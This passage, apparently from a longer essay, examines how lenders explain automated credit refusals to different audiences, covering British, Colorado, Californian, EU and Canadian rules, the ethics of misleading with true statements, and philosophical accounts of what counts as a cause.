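The specific reasons that Terry Fischl wanted from GMAC would have been of little use to a bank examiner, who would have needed to know how the company treated its other applicants. A programmer looking for a fault in the scoring would have needed different information from either of them. Supporters of audience-tailored explanation think such differences are normal. A rule that fixes one list of reasons may suit the applicant, but the list won't answer other people's legitimate questions about the decision.

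### What an explanation is for

The philosopher Carlos Zednik argued in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) that a computer system is opaque only to people who don't know the facts about it that matter to them. Different facts matter to the people who build a system, act on its outputs, inspect it or live with its decisions. Zednik sorted their questions using a scheme adapted from the neuroscientist David Marr. Some people ask what a system does and why, others how it turns inputs into outputs, and others where in the machinery a particular step happens. An explanation succeeds if it answers the question well enough for the person to carry out their role.

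Ana's question is of the first kind. If every applicant's credit file suddenly began to earn zero points for age, the lender's programmers would ask the other two kinds of question. The answer would be a line of faulty code, and Ana would learn very little from it.

Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson made a related proposal in *Explanatory Pragmatism* (2022) and applied it to a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness will recover. They treat explaining as something one person does for another, and judge an explanation by whether it gives its audience the understanding they need for a given purpose. They see an advantage in having to state that purpose. Suppose the lender calls its model explainable because its staff can find and fix errors, and Ana calls it unexplainable because she can't tell how to challenge it. The lender and Ana may agree on every fact about the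 model and differ only in their values, because they disagree about what explanations are for.

The complaint that almost anything could count as relevant applies less to Zednik, Nyrup and Robinson than to van Fraassen, because whether an explanation helps someone do a particular task is a matter of fact. But someone still has to specify the task. If the lender does, it can assume that Ana only wants to improve her score and leave out the limit cut, which gives it back most of the freedom that the theory was supposed to take away.

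### Six types of explanation

The most detailed official version of this approach is British. In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*. The guidance describes six types of explanation:

- Rationale: the reasons for the decision, in non-technical language.
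- Responsibility: who developed and runs the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
- Data: what information went into the decision, and what the developers used to train and test the model.
- Fairness: what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably.
- Safety and performance: what it did to make the system accurate, reliable and secure.
- Impact: how it considered and monitored the system's effects on individuals and on society.

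Each type of explanation can cover either the process (how the organisation designed and governs the system) or the outcome in one case. For fairness, "We test approval rates every quarter" is a process explanation, while telling Ana that people with similar files got the same result is an outcome explanation.

An organisation chooses among the types of explanation by considering five contextual factors: the domain it works in, the impact of the decision, the data, the urgency and the audience. The ICO and the institute had put several scenarios to two citizens' juries, whose members cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice than in medicine, where they gave more weight to accuracy. The guidance then sets out six tasks.

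1. Decide which types to give priority, based on the setting and on what is at stake for the person.
2. Collect and prepare data with later explanations in mind.
3. Build a system from which staff can extract the information they will need.
4. Translate the model's results into reasons that people can understand.
5. Train the staff who will use the system, including in its limitations.
6. Decide how to present the explanation.

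The guidance recommends layered explanations for the last task. The person first gets the priority types of explanation, usually including rationale and responsibility, and can then ask for the others. An organisation that follows the tasks in order has to think about explanations before it chooses a model, so it can't easily claim afterwards that its model is too complicated to explain.

Here is how the types might apply to Ana, to a loan officer who reviews her refusal and to an outside auditor.

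| Type | Ana | Loan officer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Better income or utilisation would each have been enough | All five scores, the pass mark and the rules behind the points | How the lender set the points and the pass mark |
| Responsibility | Whom to ask for a review | What the officer may overrule | Who approved the model and each later change |
| Data | Her five records and where they came from | The same records, with dates and any known errors | The past loans used to set the points |
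| Fairness | How the lender checks for unequal treatment | Known biases to watch for | Approval rates by group and district |
| Safety and performance | How often the score is wrong about people like her | How reliable it is just below the pass mark | Error rates over several years |
| Impact | How a refusal may affect her | What a wrong refusal would cost her | The effects of refusals on all applicants |

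The columns differ a good deal, but they describe the same system, and the auditor could check nearly every entry in Ana's column. This example shows the approach at its best, because nobody has to read material meant for someone else and Ana gets much more than the two or three phrases in an American credit notice.

Even so, a lender could fill in every cell without mentioning the limit cut. Under "data" it could truthfully write that Ana's utilisation came from its own card records. Under "responsibility" it could name everyone who worked on the scoring model without naming the separate department that made the cut. The six types concern the AI system, and the cut that changed Ana's result happened outside it. Because the guidance extends to the source of the data, an auditor might well discover the cut by asking where the utilisation figures came from, but the auditor would have to think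 to ask.

The guidance has never been a statutory code, so an organisation doesn't break the law just by ignoring it. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, and the ICO then marked the guidance as under review. The Act relaxes the restrictions on significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but in return requires organisations to give people information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It doesn't specify which of the six types of explanation that information should cover. The ICO announced in June 2025 that it would update its guidance on automated decisions and develop a statutory code of practice on AI, which could give the same ideas more legal force.

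### What Colorado gives each reader

*Senate Bill 26-189*, a Colorado statute, provides for different explanations for different readers. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as lending, housing, employment and insurance. It covers an automated system whose output is more than a minor factor in the decision and affects the result. The organisation that uses the system is the "deployer", and a company that supplies it is the "developer".

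| Reader | What the act provides |
|---|---|
| Consumer, after an adverse outcome | A plain-language description of the decision and of the system's role, within 30 days. On request, the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used |
| Human reviewer | Enough information to understand the output's intended use, material limitations, categories of inputs and "principal factors" |
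| Deployer | Intended uses, known harmful uses and limitations, categories of training data, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review |

The act doesn't require anybody to give the reviewer source code, model weights or other trade secrets. The consumer can ask for a review, which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The consumer can also ask for instructions on correcting wrong data, but scores, predictions and opinions are exempt from correction.

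The reviewer is entitled to the principal factors, but the act does not entitle the consumer to them. A bare description of the decision and the system's role could read: "We refused your loan. An automated score decided the outcome." If Ana asked for more, she could learn that the lender used employment records and credit data, but not which of them counted against her. Federal law would still entitle her to the principal reasons because she applied for credit, but an applicant for a flat or a job may have no such protection.

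Colorado's earlier act, passed in 2024, required more disclosure. Deployers would have had to state the principal reason or reasons for an adverse decision, how and how much the system contributed to it, and what data the system processed and where that data came from. The state repealed the act before it took effect. The law firm Davis Polk lists detailed consumer disclosures among the controversial elements that legislators dropped in May 2026, along with impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care.

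The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft filed on 11 August, would put the reasons back by requiring the notice to describe the principal ones specifically and accurately. A deployer that couldn't explain them would be in breach. If a reason is based on an inference, such as a guess about someone's social class from their address and work history, the notice would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. If a reason is based on a score, the notice would have to disclose the score. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord tells a tenant that a risk score of 82 out of 100 led to a deposit of two months' rent.

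However, an explanation needs little detail to count as "specific" under the draft. "Credit score and length of employment" is enough, and so is "health condition information", even though a reader would have to guess which condition mattered.

Ana would gain less from the draft than the tenant. A lender that sends a federal credit notice would only have to add a way to request information about the system and an explanation of her rights, not the score or any further reasons. The information she requested could still help her, because the August draft would make deployers name every source of personal data, including the original source of anything that came through an intermediary. If Ana's utilisation had reached the scoring model through a credit agency, the lender would have to name itself as the original source. She still wouldn't learn that the lender had cut her limit, but she would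 know whose records to ask about.

If an automated system had strongly influenced the cut, the lender would arguably have had to explain it in a separate notice too, because the act counts a decision that "materially reduces or restricts" access to a service as an adverse outcome.

### The dispute over the rules

The department published a revised draft on 6 October. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gave the deadline for comments as 26 October, or later if the public hearing continued. Final rules are due by 1 January 2027 and may differ from both drafts.

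Crenshaw (2026) objected to several parts of the October version of the rules in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. That version would let consumers who request their personal data see the final score or ranking. Crenshaw says competitors or fraudsters could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates, and proposes disclosing only the categories of data behind the scores. He would also replace the names of data sources with categories such as "public records". Under those changes, Ana could lose both her score of 85 and the reference to her own lender's records.

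Reverse engineering is a reasonable worry when somebody can collect thousands of scores. It is a much weaker reason to keep one applicant from seeing one score, especially since American lenders already have to disclose the credit-agency scores they use.

Crenshaw's other main objection is about causation. The October draft presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker looked at it, and the decision agreed with it. He replies that agreement doesn't show influence when a trained reviewer may have reached the same conclusion independently. That is correct. If a loan officer would have refused Ana without seeing her score, the score made no difference. But only the lender could have evidence of what the officer would have done, which is a good reason to presume influence and let the lender rebut it, as the draft does. Crenshaw also wants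 the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed human criteria, such as cut-offs. Ana's points table might then fall outside the law entirely, although it decides her application more completely than many neural networks would.

Technology and banking groups also asked for changes, telling the hearing on 26 October that the rules might conflict with existing laws and left too little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. On the consumer side, EPIC, a privacy organisation, filed comments with two other groups and testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers go on avoiding responsibility for harm.

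### California, Europe and Canada

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's act. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that Californians will be able to request the parameters that generated an output, the output itself and how the business used it. This is a fuller account than Colorado's act provides for, but California's rules cover fewer systems because they apply only where a business makes the decision without human involvement.

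The European Union's AI Act also sets different explanation requirements for different audiences. Article 13 requires suppliers of high-risk systems, including most systems that score individuals' credit, to make them transparent enough for the organisations deploying them to interpret their outputs. Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In 2026 the EU postponed the requirements for such high-risk systems from August of that year to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same classification of systems, so it will probably have little effect before then.

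European borrowers don't have to wait that long. National laws under the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated means, the borrower can ask a person at the lender for a comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also put their own case and request a review. In its 2025 Dun and Bradstreet judgment, the Court of Justice had already found a right to an intelligible explanation in general data protection law. The directive would have the advantage for Ana of combining explanation and review in one procedure, so she could hear the reasons before arguing with them.

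Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds federal departments but not private lenders, requires fuller explanations when the stakes are higher. Officials rate each system's impact from level I to level IV. For a level I system, a general account of common results is enough. At higher levels, a person who is refused something gets an individual explanation, and at the top two levels they get it without having to ask. The explanation must cover the system's role, the data and its source, the criteria, the output, and the principal factors behind the decision. People refused something at the top two levels therefore automatically receive information that the Colorado statute reserves for the reviewer.

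### True accounts that do not fit together

Two true explanations can lead their readers to beliefs that can't both be right. Suppose the lender's letter to Ana uses the all-applicants comparison and gives length of employment as the main reason, while its review software uses the pass-mark comparison and gives the loan officer card utilisation instead. Both are correct. Ana asks for a review and sends proof that she has been in her field for ten years and that her new job is permanent. The officer sees that even full marks for employment would leave her at 99, and upholds the refusal. Ana has used her one chance on a point that couldn't have succeeded. The officer, who knows nothing about the letter, wonders why she didn't mention her card.

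Accounts of the system's role can also differ between audiences. A lender benefits from telling a regulator that its loan officers make the decisions, because human involvement may take the system outside the Californian rules and help to rebut the presumption in Colorado's October draft. The same lender may find it easier to tell a disappointed applicant that the computer decided. If officers look at every case but almost never overrule the score, both accounts are partly true. Anyone who compared them would want to know how often the officers disagree with the score.

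Tailoring explanations to different audiences doesn't have to produce such results. Railton's idea that actual explanations supply parts of a full text suggests a reasonable test. Someone who holds the lender's complete records should be able to derive every audience's account from them, and to show each reader the other accounts without undermining that reader's conclusions. Ana's letter and the officer's screen pass the first part of this test but fail the second.

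None of these laws requires anyone to run such a test. The British guidance comes closest. It asks organisations to document the reasoning behind their explanations, and an annex describes assurance cases, which are structured arguments that tie each claim about a system to evidence. But organisations write these themselves. Colorado's August draft would require communications to consumers to be accurate and not misleading, but it wouldn't require the reviewer's information to match the consumer's notice.

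Enforcement in Colorado is also likely to be limited. Deployers must keep records for three years, so evidence of a mismatch should survive. But only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and the act gives consumers no new right to sue. Until 2030, deployers will usually have 60 days to correct a violation after receiving notice of it. For the first year, the legislature gave the department $46,190, assuming the work needed 0.4 of an additional full-time post, which is unlikely to be enough to compare many letters with many review files.

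### Whether the weakest reader gets the least

Under the Colorado statute, the reader with the least power gets the least detailed explanation. The developer knows everything about the system and chooses what documentation to write. The deployer receives that documentation, and the reviewer, whom the deployer appoints, receives the principal factors. The consumer gets a description, and some of what she can request reaches her only if the developer passed it to the deployer. The August draft would help a little by advising developers to include instructions for finding the main factors behind an output, but it uses "should" for this and "must" for many other duties. A lender that builds a model only for its own use doesn't count as a developer, so it has no duty to write this documentation.

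Defenders of tailoring can fairly answer that an account's length is a poor measure of how well it treats the reader. Ana doesn't want the auditor's error rates. A short letter that named income and utilisation, and added that the lender had cut her limit, would serve her better than a hundred pages of documentation. The ICO's layers also allow more detail to follow a short first answer. Colorado requires a deployer that withholds a trade secret to tell the consumer, so she at least knows that something is missing.

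This answer works for differences that suit the reader's purpose. The gap between Ana's account and the reviewer's is harder to defend, because the two of them are about to discuss the same decision. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the Colorado rules by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, argues that people can't use a right to human review unless they can first identify the grounds of the decision and investigate what may be wrong with them. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the August draft says the reviewer should be independent where feasible, know the subject, have real authority to change the decision, and work without the help of another automated system, and it would give the deployer 45 days to finish. These conditions would improve the review itself, but even an independent and well-trained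 reviewer can only respond to the objections Ana thinks of raising.

The applicant should receive the same factors that the reviewer receives as grounds for the decision, in plain language and before the review begins. The reviewer should also see the notice sent to the applicant. This rule would close most of the gap. Colorado's act already requires that the reviewer's information be available without source code or weights, so trade secrecy would be a weak objection to sharing the same factors with Ana. The lender could still give programmers, auditors and regulators whatever else they need. Ana and the loan officer would both have the letter and the list of factors, so either could notice if the two accounts didn't match.

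## The case that selected reasons mislead even when true

Comparing the two accounts would not expose a false impression that both create. Critics of selection worry about such impressions because an explainer can create one using only true statements. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, gives the example of a professor who wants to push a brilliant student out of academia and writes a reference praising only her command of English and her attendance at tutorials. Both remarks are true, but readers will think she is a weak student because they will assume the professor had nothing better to say.

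A lender's letter can mislead in the same way. If the lender writes "length of employment", it asserts only that this factor was a principal reason. But Ana expects a helpful explainer to mention whatever mattered most, so she will assume that any factors the letter leaves out mattered little. She would then probably believe, wrongly, that more time in her job would have got her the loan, that her income and card utilisation were good enough, and that the lender had not contributed to the refusal.

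Because of these mistakes, Ana might wait two years before applying again and leave her card balance where it is, when paying it down could have got her the loan within months.

### Lying and misleading

The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Just go ahead and lie* (2012) that, other things being equal, misleading someone is no better than lying to them, and that people who feel a need to deceive "might as well just go ahead and lie". She acknowledges in *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* that many people, including many philosophers, think misleading is better.

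As Barber reconstructs Saul's argument, lying could be worse than misleading only if the outcome, motive or method differed. The outcome and motive can be identical, and the difference in method is as trivial as that between stabbing someone and shooting them. Barber adds that some differences in method do matter, such as that between asking for a neighbour's bicycle and taking it in the night, but he agrees with Saul that this one doesn't. On Saul's view, a lender that wrote "length of employment" to stop Ana asking about her card would act just as badly as one that wrote "nothing we did affected your score".

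Jonathan Adler had considered and rejected a similar argument in 1997. Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, defends the moral difference between lying and misleading by its effect on a speaker's credibility. People who catch someone misleading them can no longer trust what that person implies but can still trust what the person states outright, whereas people who catch a liar can trust neither. Webber's example is a television interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked the politician Michael Howard the same yes-or-no question twelve times. Howard obviously kept evading it, but he never told a direct lie. Webber thinks this may even have made Howard's outright statements more credible. Sam Berstler, in *What's the Good of Language?*, argues that lying also deserves stronger condemnation because a liar unfairly breaks a convention of truthfulness that gives words their meaning, while a misleader keeps to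 it.

Barber replies to Webber that an act can damage more kinds of credibility without being a worse wrong. Webber's argument is also weaker in Ana's case than in a television interviewer's, because it depends on the victim being able to ask a direct question afterwards. Someone who receives a form letter may not suspect there is anything to ask.

Contrary to Webber, Rees (2014) argues in *Better lie!* that misleading is generally worse than lying. A liar needs listeners only to accept what he asserts, while a misleader also needs them to infer something he hasn't said, and so exploits a greater trust. Ana's case fits this argument, because she goes wrong by reading the letter as a reasonable person would read an honest answer, and a more suspicious applicant might have been safer.

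Whichever of them is right, the lender can't defend its letter just by pointing out that it is true. It also can't blame Ana for drawing conclusions. Webber, following Adler and Saul, holds that people in a conversation must assume that the other person is cooperating. The context may also add to the lender's duties. Webber (2023) notes that the comparison between lying and misleading may differ for someone who has sworn to tell the whole truth. Lenders swear no oath, but Regulation B forbids them to leave out a principal reason, so their silence about a factor matters more than silence in ordinary conversation.

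### How deceivers and their targets see it

In *Artful Paltering* (2017), Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues studied paltering, which is misleading others with true statements. Of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52 per cent said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 21 per cent said the same of outright lies. Nearly a third regarded their palters as honest, compared with 5 per cent for their lies.

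The executive survey needs more caution than the rest of the paper. Other researchers have accused Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, of falsifying data in other studies, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her co-authors record who collected the data, reports that three of them said she was involved in collecting the data for this survey but not for the paper's other studies. The fourth did not know. Todd Rogers, one of the three, has posted the survey data online.

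In a face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played the owner of land that was worth far more if the buyer planned to develop it commercially. The buyer, trained by the researchers, did plan to. When the student asked about this, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered by saying, truthfully, that the firm had only ever developed residential property. The students then wrote down the lowest price they would accept, and later learned the truth.

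| Buyer's answer | Students who expected commercial use | Lowest acceptable price, average | Buyer's honesty, rated from 1 to 7 after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter, a true but misleading statement, deceived the students about as well as the lie did, and they resented it about as much. The differences were not statistically significant.

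In an online negotiation among 98 pairs, buyers instructed to palter (mislead with true statements) rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7 on average, while the sellers, once they knew the truth, rated it at 2.8. These buyers made 16 per cent more profit than honest buyers when they reached a deal, but they failed to reach a deal 15 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent for honest buyers, which cancelled out the gain.

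People who imagined paltering judged themselves less ethical when they did it in response to a direct question. The researchers asked 255 people to imagine selling a car with engine trouble and telling the buyer, truthfully, that it had started without problems in freezing weather. They rated their own ethics 2.7 on a seven-point scale if the buyer had asked about the engine and 3.4 if the buyer had not.

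The experiments suggest that a lender's staff could sincerely consider a letter honest when Ana, if she knew everything, would call it deceptive, so their sincerity is weak evidence that the letter is fair. When an applicant has asked for reasons, the letter is also a reply to a direct question, the situation in which people judged paltering most harshly. However, bargaining over land and cars differs from writing credit notices, and popular opinion can't settle whether Saul or Webber is right.

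### Half-truths and silence

American securities law distinguishes silence from half-truths. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) concerned a company whose subsidiary stored, among other things, a fuel oil containing close to 3 per cent sulphur. A United Nations agency had adopted a rule that would limit sulphur in shipping fuel to 0.5 per cent from 2020, but the company did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. When the company announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell by about 41 per cent. An investor, Moab Partners, sued under a securities rule that forbids both false statements and omissions that make a company's statements misleading.

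The Court held unanimously that this rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A pure omission is saying nothing when the silence has no particular meaning. A half-truth is a true statement that leaves out critical qualifying information. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

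The decision does not govern credit notices, but the distinction helps sort out Ana's complaints. The Court mentioned the classic example of a seller who discloses two possible new roads near a property but conceals a third that might cut through it. A lender that lists employment and utilisation but leaves out income does something similar.

The limit cut is less straightforward. A lender that writes only "length of employment" has said nothing about Ana's card, so it could call its silence about the cut a pure omission. That would be harder if it wrote "card utilisation", because it would be citing her high utilisation while leaving out that it had helped cause it. Ana would therefore have a stronger complaint about the cut if the lender gave the second reason, even though it is the more useful of the two.

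Moab argued that investors know companies must disclose important trends, so they will take silence to mean that there are none. The Court rejected this because the rule requires an actual statement that the omission makes misleading. Ana's lender made a statement when it sent her a list of principal reasons. The law requires this list to be complete, so she can reasonably infer that nothing else was a principal reason. The Court did not decide what makes a statement misleading enough to count as a half-truth, and credit notices raise the same question.

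### When a selected explanation wrongs someone

The arguments about ethics and law suggest that an explainer wrongs the recipient of a selected explanation when these conditions hold:

1. The explanation invites a false inference, meaning one that an ordinary reader would draw from the reasons given.
2. The inference matters to what the person will do, such as reapplying, correcting a record or making a complaint.
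3. The explainer knew that readers would draw the inference, or should have known.

Not every poor explanation meets these conditions. If the lender wrote only that Ana scored 85 and needed 100, it would break Regulation B and give her little to act on, but it would be unlikely to give her a false belief about the remedy. If the lender left out her 18 points for recent applications, she might wrongly assume she had full marks there, but this would hardly affect her plans. The reason "length of employment" clearly meets the first two conditions. It is harder to tell whether it meets the third when nobody at the lender picked that reason.

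Companies like short lists of factors partly because software can produce them. A program that compares Ana's points with an average and prints the largest gap has no intention of deceiving her. Webber defines misleading as an attempt to convey something false, and Barber's definition of dishonesty requires a speaker who knows that what they express is untrue. By these definitions, nobody misled Ana or was dishonest with her. But she holds the same false belief, and wastes the same time acting on it, as if somebody had deceived her deliberately.

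The phrase "should have known" makes the lender responsible for carelessness as well as deceit. The lender chose the method and could easily have tested the result by recalculating Ana's score with full marks for employment. Securities law provides a precedent for this too. The rule in the Macquarie case targets fraud, but the U.S. Supreme Court contrasted it with section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which allows negligence claims when a company omits required facts from the statement it files to register securities.

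Webber also discusses what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, in which a speaker hides that they don't care whether what they convey is true. Webber points out that people can do this while asserting only truths, and he thinks others should treat it as severely as they treat misleading. A lender comes close to this if it presents its automated letters as informative but has never asked what applicants will conclude from them.

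### What a short list takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues explain how such letters can go wrong even when a lender means well. They group counterfactual explanations and principal reasons as "feature-highlighting explanations", because both point to a few factors and withhold the rest. But a counterfactual is advice about how to get a different result, while a principal reason is a factor that counted against the applicant, who deserves to know it even if they can't change it. Ana misread "length of employment" because she took a principal reason as advice.

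For either kind to be useful, they argue, four assumptions have to hold, and people rarely state or defend them.

The first assumption is that a change in a factor corresponds to something a person can do. To raise her income, Ana could look for another job, ask for a raise or work longer hours, and each would affect her file differently. If she stayed in her job and waited for a raise, she would also earn points for employment. She might then reach 100 with 9 more points for income and 6 for employment, so advice to find 15 points from income alone would overstate how much more income she needed.

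The second assumption is that data about other people can show how to compare one factor with another. One lender's data might make an extra year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income and another's might make it equivalent to $10,000, so the two could give the same applicant different explanations. Neither figure reflects how hard the changes would be for her. Barocas and his co-authors would rather measure changes by the money, effort or time they take, but this varies between people. A lender that always mentioned the easiest change could also hide that its decision depended largely on something the applicant couldn't change, such as race.

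Third, the explanation can leave out the rest of the person's life. An applicant whose letter cites "length of employment" might stay in a job even when another offers much better health insurance. People's other plans can also affect factors that the lender didn't mention. If the letter listed only income, Ana might change jobs to earn more, unaware that this would lose her points for length of employment.

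Finally, such explanations can mislead if the model changes, if more of a favourable factor doesn't always help, or if there are outcomes other than approval and refusal. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so Ana could follow the advice and find that it no longer works. Wachter and her co-authors have proposed that lenders should treat a counterfactual as a promise and honour it even if the model has changed. A model might also score applicants with two to four years in a job above those with five or more, in which case "length of employment" would not tell an applicant whether hers was too short or too long. And an applicant who is told how to qualify for an expensive loan may still not know how to get a cheaper one.

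### Autonomy, power and secrecy

A lender could avoid some of these mistakes if it knew more about Ana, but Barocas and his colleagues think this leads to a paradox. Explanations are supposed to give people more control over their lives. But to choose the most useful reasons, the lender has to judge what is good for Ana, and it can't judge well without knowing about her health, family and plans. Collecting this information would invade her privacy, which is part of her autonomy. People tell their lawyers such things and let them make some decisions, but lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests. Lenders generally have no such duty to applicants.

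The second tension is that the lender has the power to choose an explanation that favours itself whenever the applicant's preferences are unclear. For example, it could tell Ana what she would need to get a loan at the interest rate most profitable to the lender, and she might not realise that other rates were available.

Secrecy limits the obvious remedy, which is to let applicants choose for themselves. A lender could offer Ana several counterfactuals or an online tool for trying out changes to her file. But someone who collected enough answers might be able to reconstruct the model, so companies that want to keep their models secret are unlikely to let people explore freely.

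Barocas and his co-authors propose that lenders should at least have to disclose how they generate explanations. This would help Ana a little, because if she knew that the letter compared her with all applicants, she might realise that it wasn't advice. She still wouldn't know what would have been enough for approval. The paper also suggests considering a legal duty to act in the recipient's best interests when explaining a decision. This would help her more, because the lender couldn't leave out the limit cut merely to avoid a complaint. Lenders would surely resist owing this duty to people they have just turned down. The paper relies on reasoning and invented examples, so it shows how applicants could be misled but not how many are, and it calls for research into what people do after reading these explanations.

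### Can the lender avoid misleading anyone?

Defenders of selection can reply that every explanation omits something; even Ana's full points table omits the limit cut. That reply doesn't answer the critics, who object only to omissions that lead to a harmful false belief. For example, nobody would say the lender's letter cheated Ana by leaving out her 22 points for the age of her credit file.

Another reply is that Ana can ask again. Webber cites Adler's suggestion of a catch-all question: "to the best of your knowledge, are there other relevant facts?" A right to an answer would help Ana even if she didn't know that the limit cut mattered. The lender would have to disclose the cut, lie or visibly avoid the question. But people who think they already have the answer seldom look for another. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier negotiation exercise in which buyers of a computer with a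 faulty hard drive never learned about the fault unless they asked directly.

The best reply is that the lender can avoid misleading Ana without telling her everything. The U.S. Supreme Court made the same point about companies. Under the fraud rule, they must add what is needed to keep their statements from misleading, but they don't have to disclose every important fact. A few sentences on what would have changed the result and on the limit cut would be enough for Ana.

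A lender using hundreds of factors couldn't predict every conclusion applicants might draw, so the third condition holds it responsible only for those it should have foreseen. These would include the belief that more time in the job was the remedy, which the lender can foresee and check with simple arithmetic. The limit cut would remain in dispute, because the lender could insist that the cut was only part of the background to Ana's refusal and that leaving it out misled nobody about the cause.

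## Whether the line between causes and background conditions is a value judgement

The lender's defence assumes that there is a fact about whether the limit cut caused Ana's refusal or was only part of the background. If there is, a reviewer could find out whether the lender was right to leave out the cut. If the line depends on values, whoever draws it also decides who is responsible, and here the lender would be deciding its own responsibility. People could agree on what happened, and that Ana would have got the loan with either her old limit or a better income score, and still draw the line differently.

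### Where philosophers draw the line

Mill held that the real cause was all the conditions together, and he thought people capricious for naming just one. Lewis was equally unimpressed by this practice, but he counted each condition as a cause. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, quote Lewis's remark that he had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination".

In 1940, R. G. Collingwood connected causes with control. In his example, a car takes a corner too fast, skids and overturns. The driver thinks the cause was his speed, the county surveyor thinks it was the road surface, and the manufacturer thinks it was the design of the car. Each names the condition he could have changed. Collingwood accepted the odd consequence that the accident has no cause for a spectator who can change nothing.

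Hart and Honoré thought common sense was more principled than this. Their first principle is that people pick out abnormal conditions as causes. Alicke (1992), in *Culpable Causation*, repeats their example of a man with a stomach ulcer who gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips, because he has the ulcer every day, but his doctor blames the ulcer, because most people can eat parsnips safely. Their second principle gives priority to voluntary acts. If one man drops a cigarette in some bracken and another deliberately pours petrol on the dying flames, the second man caused the forest fire. According to Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law*, they held that the line between causes and mere conditions is often a matter of fact, not legal policy.

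J. L. Mackie argued that anyone who asks a causal question assumes a causal field, a range of cases within which they are looking for a difference. Someone who asks what caused a man's skin cancer may want to know why he has it now and didn't before. The field is then his own life, and exposure to radiation could be the cause. But if they want to know why he fell ill when other men exposed to the same radiation did not, the exposure is part of the field and can't be the cause.

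Germund Hesslow (1988) held that which condition people select as the cause depends on the objects of comparison. In a population where nearly everyone can digest milk, for example, a lactose-intolerant person who falls ill after drinking it differs from the others in their genes. Where hardly anyone can digest it, the person differs in having drunk the milk. On Hesslow's account, people choose the comparison to suit their interests, but the facts then determine the cause.

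| View | What it implies about the limit cut |
|---|---|
| Mill | It is one condition among many, and nobody is entitled to call it, or Ana's utilisation, the whole cause |
| Lewis | It is a cause, and so are her income and the pass mark |
| Collingwood | It is the cause for the lender, which could have left the limit alone, but not for Ana, who can only pay down her card |
| Hart and Honoré | It is the cause, because such cuts are rare and the lender chose to make this one |
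| Mackie | It is the cause if the field is Ana's own record over three months, and background if the field is customers whose limits the lender had cut |
| Hesslow | It is the cause in a comparison with Ben, if the lender left his limit alone, and background in a comparison with a better-paid applicant whose limit it also cut |

None of these views makes the cut a background condition for every question. A lender that calls it background is therefore relying on a particular comparison, which Ana may not have asked for.

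Hart and Honoré come closest to giving a single factual answer, but their principles don't fit the case perfectly. The man with the petrol wanted a fire, whereas the lender presumably didn't cut Ana's limit in order to refuse her a loan two months later. Their account therefore depends mainly on abnormality, by which they meant more than rarity. When flowers die for lack of water, people blame the gardener and not the neighbours, who didn't water them either, because watering was the gardener's job. By that standard, the cut is abnormal if lenders ought not to cut the limits of customers who pay on time, though the lender's risk department might regard it as routine.

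A choice that depends on somebody's purpose isn't necessarily a value judgement, though. The wife and the doctor are asking different questions, and each could accept the other's answer without changing any moral view. Better evidence of a value judgement would come from people who consider the same facts and the same question but name different causes because they disagree about what is right.

### Experiments on rules and blame

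Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, told people about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both usually take them. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Each participant rated one statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and 2.8 for the same statement about the assistant. Rarity can't easily explain the difference, since both groups usually took pens.

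Alicke had found a similar effect with a rule that had even less to do with the outcome. He asked 174 students about John, who was driving at about 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone when he hit another car and injured its driver. Half the students read that John was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and the other half that he wanted to hide a vial of cocaine from them. Every version also included another cause, which was either spilled oil, a branch covering a stop sign, or another driver who ran the stop sign. John was named as the primary cause by 69 of the 87 students who read about the cocaine and 43 of the 87 who read about the present. Even when the other driver had run the stop sign, 17 of 29 students named John in the cocaine version, compared with 8 of 29 in the present version.

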